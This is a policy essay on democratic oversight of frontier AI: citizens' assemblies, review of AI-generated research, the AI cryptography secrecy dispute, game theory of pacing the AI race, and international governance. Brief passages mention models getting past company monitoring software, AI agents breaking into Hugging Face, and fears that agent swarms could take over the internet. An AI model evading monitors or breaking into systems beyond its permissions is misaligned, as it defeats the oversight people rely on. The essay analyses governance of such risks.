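| South Korea's reactor panel, announcement to recommendation | About 4 months |
| Cambridge's rules on recombinant DNA, first hearing to ordinance | 7½ months |
| France's climate convention, first to last session | About 8 months |

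The Snohomish figure leaves out the months of recruitment beforehand and the time the council needs to act on the report. Anthropic released Fable 5 two days after the members voted. A country that held a separate assembly for every model would also fall behind. If three companies each released a model every ten weeks, there would be about 16 models a year, and a country running one assembly at a time could review five.

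In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. He writes that in four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

The comparison is a little unfair to assemblies, because much of what citizens decide does not change with each release. For example, whether a machine may choose which districts lose power is the same question for Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. An assembly could answer it once, in advance, and leave testers to check each new model against the answer. It might also decide that no company may use a model internally if the model gets past the company's monitoring software in more than one attempt in 1,000. About 3,000 attempts without a success would show with 95% confidence that a model is within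 that limit, and software could probably run them within days. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* adds that limits set in advance reassure citizens, who then know how far officials may go in an emergency.

Limits set in advance cover only the dangers that somebody foresaw. A standing panel could deal with some of the others. Frazier's proposed council would need its three-month briefing only once in a two-year term, so it could take up a new question without recruiting anyone or starting from the basics. If testers found an ability that no existing limit covered, the company might have to keep the model out of use for 21 days while the panel met. Two years is long enough for companies to get to know the members and lobby them, so replacing a quarter of the panel every six months would be sensible.

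### 722 manuscripts in a day

AI can also produce more research results than reviewers can handle. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three the next day over a sign error. According to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check the proof.

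That leaves roughly 400 manuscripts for people to check. If each takes two weeks, one expert would need about 15 years to check them all. Reviewing the possible consequences would also be slow. Stanford's panel considered 41 research proposals in its first year, and at that rate it would need more than 17 years for 722.

Computer checking helps with the first job but hardly at all with the second. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) points out that even a formally verified proof does not establish the security consequences people attribute to it.

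Human review can be very fast when people who know the subject well have only one result to read. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that the discovery cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's developers withdrew it from the US standards process the next day. They knew the scheme better than anyone, and no other field could count on having such reviewers for hundreds of papers at once. Anthropic has acknowledged that human researchers could become a bottleneck.

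Reviewers could save time by reading the questions instead of the answers. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. At a minute per problem, a mathematician could read them all in about 67 hours and mark those whose solution might break a code. OpenAI could then hold back the answers to those problems until someone had studied them.

This would miss problems that look harmless but have dangerous solutions, so checking the finished papers would still be useful. Suppose seven of the 722 papers are dangerous, and screening software catches each with 90% probability but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. People would then read about 42 papers instead of 722. The software would miss at least one dangerous paper in about half of such batches, which may be acceptable for mathematics but not for designing viruses.

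### The dispute over cryptography

In late 2026, a dispute arose after AI found weaknesses in cryptography. It concerned who may continue such research and how much the public may know about it. Part of the work is public. On 16 November, Anthropic privately showed several outside cryptographers its results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some new encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* describes how rumours grew until *Nature* asked, on 26 November, whether AI had cracked internet encryption.

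The secret was already leaking by then. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he knew about Anthropic's paper from a briefing, posted its title in scrambled form on 29 November. Someone had unscrambled it by the next morning.

Anthropic published four papers later that day. The main result was an attack that would need a quantum computer and would beat existing methods only on keys much larger than anyone uses. More than 20 cryptographers, who had formed a review group over the weekend, agreed that it came nowhere near breaking the current standards. Some critics said Anthropic had caused needless panic by keeping a harmless result secret for weeks. Mowshowitz thinks that people would have complained about almost any warning and that the critics wrongly assumed there was nothing else to worry about.

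The more serious findings are still secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said these weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect the new quantum-resistant standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

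The US National Security Agency (NSA) had meanwhile asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, according to The New York Times. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, to limit this work to small, clearly defined teams in close coordination with the agency. *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, a Turkish article based on reporting by Axios, adds Google to the companies asked and notes that it is unclear which complied. It also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more extensively than the public knew, and sometimes slows their development. If that is right, the United States already has a kind of stage gate for frontier AI, but without public criteria, lay members or published decisions.

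In their statement, the companies did not mention the NSA's request or announce a pause. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and would move their own systems to quantum-resistant methods by the first half of 2027. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the statement appears to confirm that the companies are continuing their tests.

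In their defence, the companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who has won the Turing Award. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser also argues that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger. For example, a pause in July might have left an enemy to find the weakness in HAWK after governments had adopted it. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) reports that she also wants organisations to prepare faster and build adaptable defences.

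Her argument is convincing against a complete halt, but less so against the narrower request. Suppose it takes 18 months to replace the vulnerable systems, and a rival would need three years to find the weakness without help. Stopping the American research would then achieve little for the public, but a thief who copied the results in the second month could attack for 16 months. Whether the rival needs three years or one, keeping the work within small teams reduces the danger of theft, and the companies seem to have accepted that much.

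Neither side is an ideal judge of how long the details should stay secret. The NSA protects American communications but also breaks foreign ones, so an undisclosed weakness could be useful to it. The companies benefit when investors hear how capable their models are. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, according to a photo caption in the article by Ben-Sasson (2026), *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*

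### What citizens can judge without the details

Citizens could help settle this dispute without seeing the mathematics. They would need to know roughly which services are exposed, how long the repairs will take, how likely someone else is to find the weakness first, and who has checked these claims. They could then say whether hospitals should get a warning before banks, how many months a company may keep a weakness secret, and how much the public should pay for faster repairs.

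Eurasia Review recommends short, dated updates that separate what scientists know from what is confidential, and state what people need to do. Its model is the European Space Agency's updates on the asteroid 2024 YR4. In February 2025 the agency cut its estimate of the chance of an impact from 2.8% to 0.001% within a week, explaining the changes as it went. But NASA could make its own calculations about the asteroid, while outsiders cannot check an estimate about a secret weakness.

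Outsiders also cannot tell whether a withheld detail would be dangerous to publish or merely embarrassing. OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries as well as the methods. An adversary might use the dates to work out how quickly the models are improving, but outsiders could also use them to check whether the companies reported the weaknesses as "promptly" as they claim.

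Governments can also reduce what citizens know. In June 2026 the White House told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments while officials implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The center is the main civilian body that tests models for the US government. Frazier's council would probably rely on it for much of its briefing, so officials could cut off that information without changing the council's formal powers.

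A few members of an assembly could get security clearance to see the secret material on behalf of the rest. Legislatures already use small committees in this way to oversee spy agencies. The outside cryptographers who read Anthropic's drafts had a similar role, although Anthropic chose them.

Clearing more members of an assembly makes a leak more likely, but clearing only a few may leave out everyone who distrusts the agency. If each person has a 2% chance of accidentally revealing a secret, briefing all 40 members gives a 55% chance of a leak, compared with 8% for four. If 12 of the 40 distrust the agency, there is a 22% chance that four members chosen by lottery include none of the 12. The government could also refuse clearance to members it finds awkward, and those it cleared could not explain their reasons to the others.

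Cleared members should therefore have a limited job. They could confirm that the public summary is accurate and that it omits details only because they are dangerous. The full record could stay sealed until the main services have replaced the vulnerable methods. A citizens' panel could then judge whether the secrecy was justified.

### Amodei's call and the replies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to slow down. He had become more worried about AI's ability to help build its successors, and about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. He warned that a swarm of agents like these could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) quotes his hope that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster if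 researchers used the time to make models safer. One extra year would also be long enough to hold five assemblies the length of Snohomish's, one after another.

The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* explains that by "pacing" Amodei meant that companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm it. He did not mean a halt to training. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators at once. Amodei also wanted American companies to agree on safety standards, with exemptions from antitrust law, and democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. But he did not want American companies to slow down by more than their lead over China.

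Other executives replied within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise about evaluators, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details were unfinished. Governments were much less receptive. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), an opinion article from the campaign group Eumans, reports that President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated. His adviser David Sacks told the companies they were free to slow down on their own. China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition".

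Nearly three months later, a slowdown is hard to see. Anthropic and OpenAI were selling new flagship models in November. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* reports that AI companies held talks with the US government in early December about coordinated oversight, apparently without an agreement so far. The companies could reply that they would have moved faster without the essay, but nobody can test that because they had not published a schedule. A promise to pace development means little without a baseline, such as a planned release date or a limit on computing power.

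### The stag hunt

Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, think rivals could slow down together because the race resembles a stag hunt. In this game, from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any hunter could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They would all prefer a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he expects someone else to. In the AI race, the stag is a pace slow enough for safety, and the hare is a temporary lead.

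Landemore and Tang see two linked races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. American companies and officials argue against binding regulation by pointing to China, so an agreement between the two countries would remove their main excuse.

Whether they are right depends on what each player gains. The numbers in this table show how good each outcome is for the player in the left-hand column.

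| | The other paces | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Player paces** | 4 | 0 |
| **Player races** | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the other player paces. On average, pacing is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pacing is better if 4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3.

If the payoff for racing alone is 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The expected payoff from racing is then 2 + 3p, and pacing would be better only if p were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a player who is certain that the other will pace does better by racing, so no assurance about the other's choice can make pacing the better option.

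Smaller changes also matter.

| Change to the first game | Pacing is better if the chance that the other paces exceeds |
|---|---|
| No change | 67% |
| Racing alone pays 3.9 | 95% |
| Racing alone pays 5 | Impossible |
| Pacing alone pays 1 | 50% |
| Pacing alone pays −2 | 80% |

More players make cooperation harder. If a company has five rivals and one defector is enough to ruin the slowdown, each rival must be about 92% likely to slow down for the chance that all five do so to reach two thirds. Linking the race among American companies to the race with China has a similar effect. If there is a 90% chance that all American companies slow down and a 70% chance that China does, the chance of both is 63%. In gene editing, a single researcher, He Jiankui, broke the conditions set in 2015.

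Landemore and Tang want to build trust through verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Verification makes each player more confident that the others are pacing. It also reduces how much a player loses by pacing alone, because a player who learns of a breach within a month can respond before falling far behind.

They say the players don't need coercion, which is reasonable for the first game, but in the prisoner's dilemma someone has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 3 for racing would cut the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 2, and the payoff when both race from 2 to −1. Pacing would then be the better choice whatever the other player did.

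Repeated interaction can also make cooperation worthwhile, without a penalty. Suppose that once one player breaks the agreement, the other will race in every later round, and so will the first. A player who races alone gains 1 now (5 instead of 4) but loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4). Cooperation is then worthwhile if the player values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. Frequent model releases provide many rounds. But this works only if nobody can win the whole contest in one round, and Amodei fears that a large enough lead in AI would let someone do so.

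### Which game companies and states are playing

Whether a company faces a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how likely its leaders think a disaster is and how much of it they expect to suffer themselves. Suppose that pacing together is worth 4 to the company, while racing alone is worth 6 if all goes well and −9 if it ends in disaster. With a 10% chance of disaster, racing alone is worth 4.5 on average, which is more than 4, so the company faces a prisoner's dilemma. With a 20% chance, racing alone is worth only 3, so the company faces a stag hunt. The change from one game to the other happens at about 13%, where racing alone and pacing together are worth the same.

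Some people in the industry are close to that boundary. In September, Altman said a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade was unacceptable. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the danger at more than 10% within ten years. Experts disagree so widely about such figures that two companies could sincerely believe they are playing different games.

The requests for shared rules are some evidence of a stag hunt, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma would hope to be the only one racing. But such a company would also want its rivals to slow down, and a company in the lead might welcome a slowdown that keeps it there. Employees have less to gain from slowing their company's rivals, and more than 1,300 at leading AI companies have asked Washington to support an international slowdown. A law that binds every American developer would work in either case, and Amodei considers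 it the most effective route.

States probably see more to gain from racing alone and more to fear from pacing alone. Amodei wrote that if America held back and China defected, the result could be Chinese geopolitical dominance. Experts in China have a similar fear about foreign companies. Global Times' *Chinese cybersecurity expert* warns that if only a handful of foreign models can find and repair software flaws, other countries in effect decide when China can defend itself. A government that takes either view might value pacing alone well below zero. If it also thinks the danger is exaggerated, as Trump does, it has little reason to give up a lead.

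The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) offers a more hopeful precedent, the November 2024 agreement between Washington and Beijing that decisions about nuclear weapons should not be left to AI. However, neither government was likely to want a machine to make those decisions, so agreeing meant giving up little, far less than a slowdown in AI development would require.

The United States also has far more AI computing capacity than China, with about 75% of the world's total against China's 15%, according to the Korea Times. With that lead, it could slow down for a while without being overtaken, whatever China did, and let Chinese inspectors verify the slowdown. While the lead lasted, the two countries would not have to settle who slows down first.

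Landemore and Tang's claim therefore seems more plausible for companies than for the two governments, at least while those governments doubt that the danger is serious. Convincing evidence of the danger could encourage cooperation more than promises would, because everyone who believed it would see less value in racing alone.

### A global assembly, the United Nations and a "Manchester Compact"

Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators cannot reassure a rival government if the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply. They propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and states.

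No treaty gives such an assembly any authority, so its power would come from its reputation. Its members could not inspect a data centre, so they would depend on technical evaluators for the facts. The assembly could still make those evaluators more credible by choosing them and setting the thresholds. The Chinese and US governments would both have to trust the organisers. Members from every country would also need to be able to contradict their own government without fear, which may be the hardest condition to meet.

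Organisers have begun some of the groundwork for international citizens' deliberation on AI. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly that started in September 2024 with support from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, among others. The assembly focused first on climate and planned to start deliberating on AI in early 2026. A separate campaign, the Citizens' Track on AI, aims to make citizens' deliberation part of international AI governance. In September 2026 it was still designing a toolkit for community assemblies.

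The campaign's main target is the UN Global Dialogue on AI, which was due to meet for the first time in Geneva in July 2026. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) explains that a UN panel of 40 scientists gathers evidence and the Dialogue uses it to give policymakers direction. All 193 member states backed the resolution that set up the panel, so both bodies have a broader mandate than any group of companies. But the Dialogue cannot order anyone to slow down, so inspectors have nothing to enforce.

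Its most useful contribution may be common measurements. The Korea Times reports that nine of twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution but share no benchmark. Two countries cannot verify that both are pacing if each measures capability in its own way. Finlay compares the present situation to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits or crash tests.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and will use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, a clear advantage over an agreement among democracies, but G20 agreements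 are political commitments that no court can enforce. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so waiting for the compact could delay rules that Parliament could make binding on its own.

A compact that promised "independent checks" would have to specify who checks, what they may see and what happens if a government refuses a check. Large training runs need big data centres, which are hard to hide, so inspectors could start by comparing a site's chips and electricity use with its declared training runs. If they had a 30% chance each month of noticing an undeclared run, they would catch 83% of five-month runs but only 30% of one-month runs. Inspectors would also miss a company's gains in speed from better algorithms, unless evaluators inside the company could see its research.

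The Korea Times suggests moving from voluntary pledges towards binding rules and an international enforcement body. The G20 could start smaller, for example by requiring each government to tell the others within 72 hours about an undeclared training run or a serious incident. That would not stop a country determined to race, but the others would find out before they had fallen far behind.
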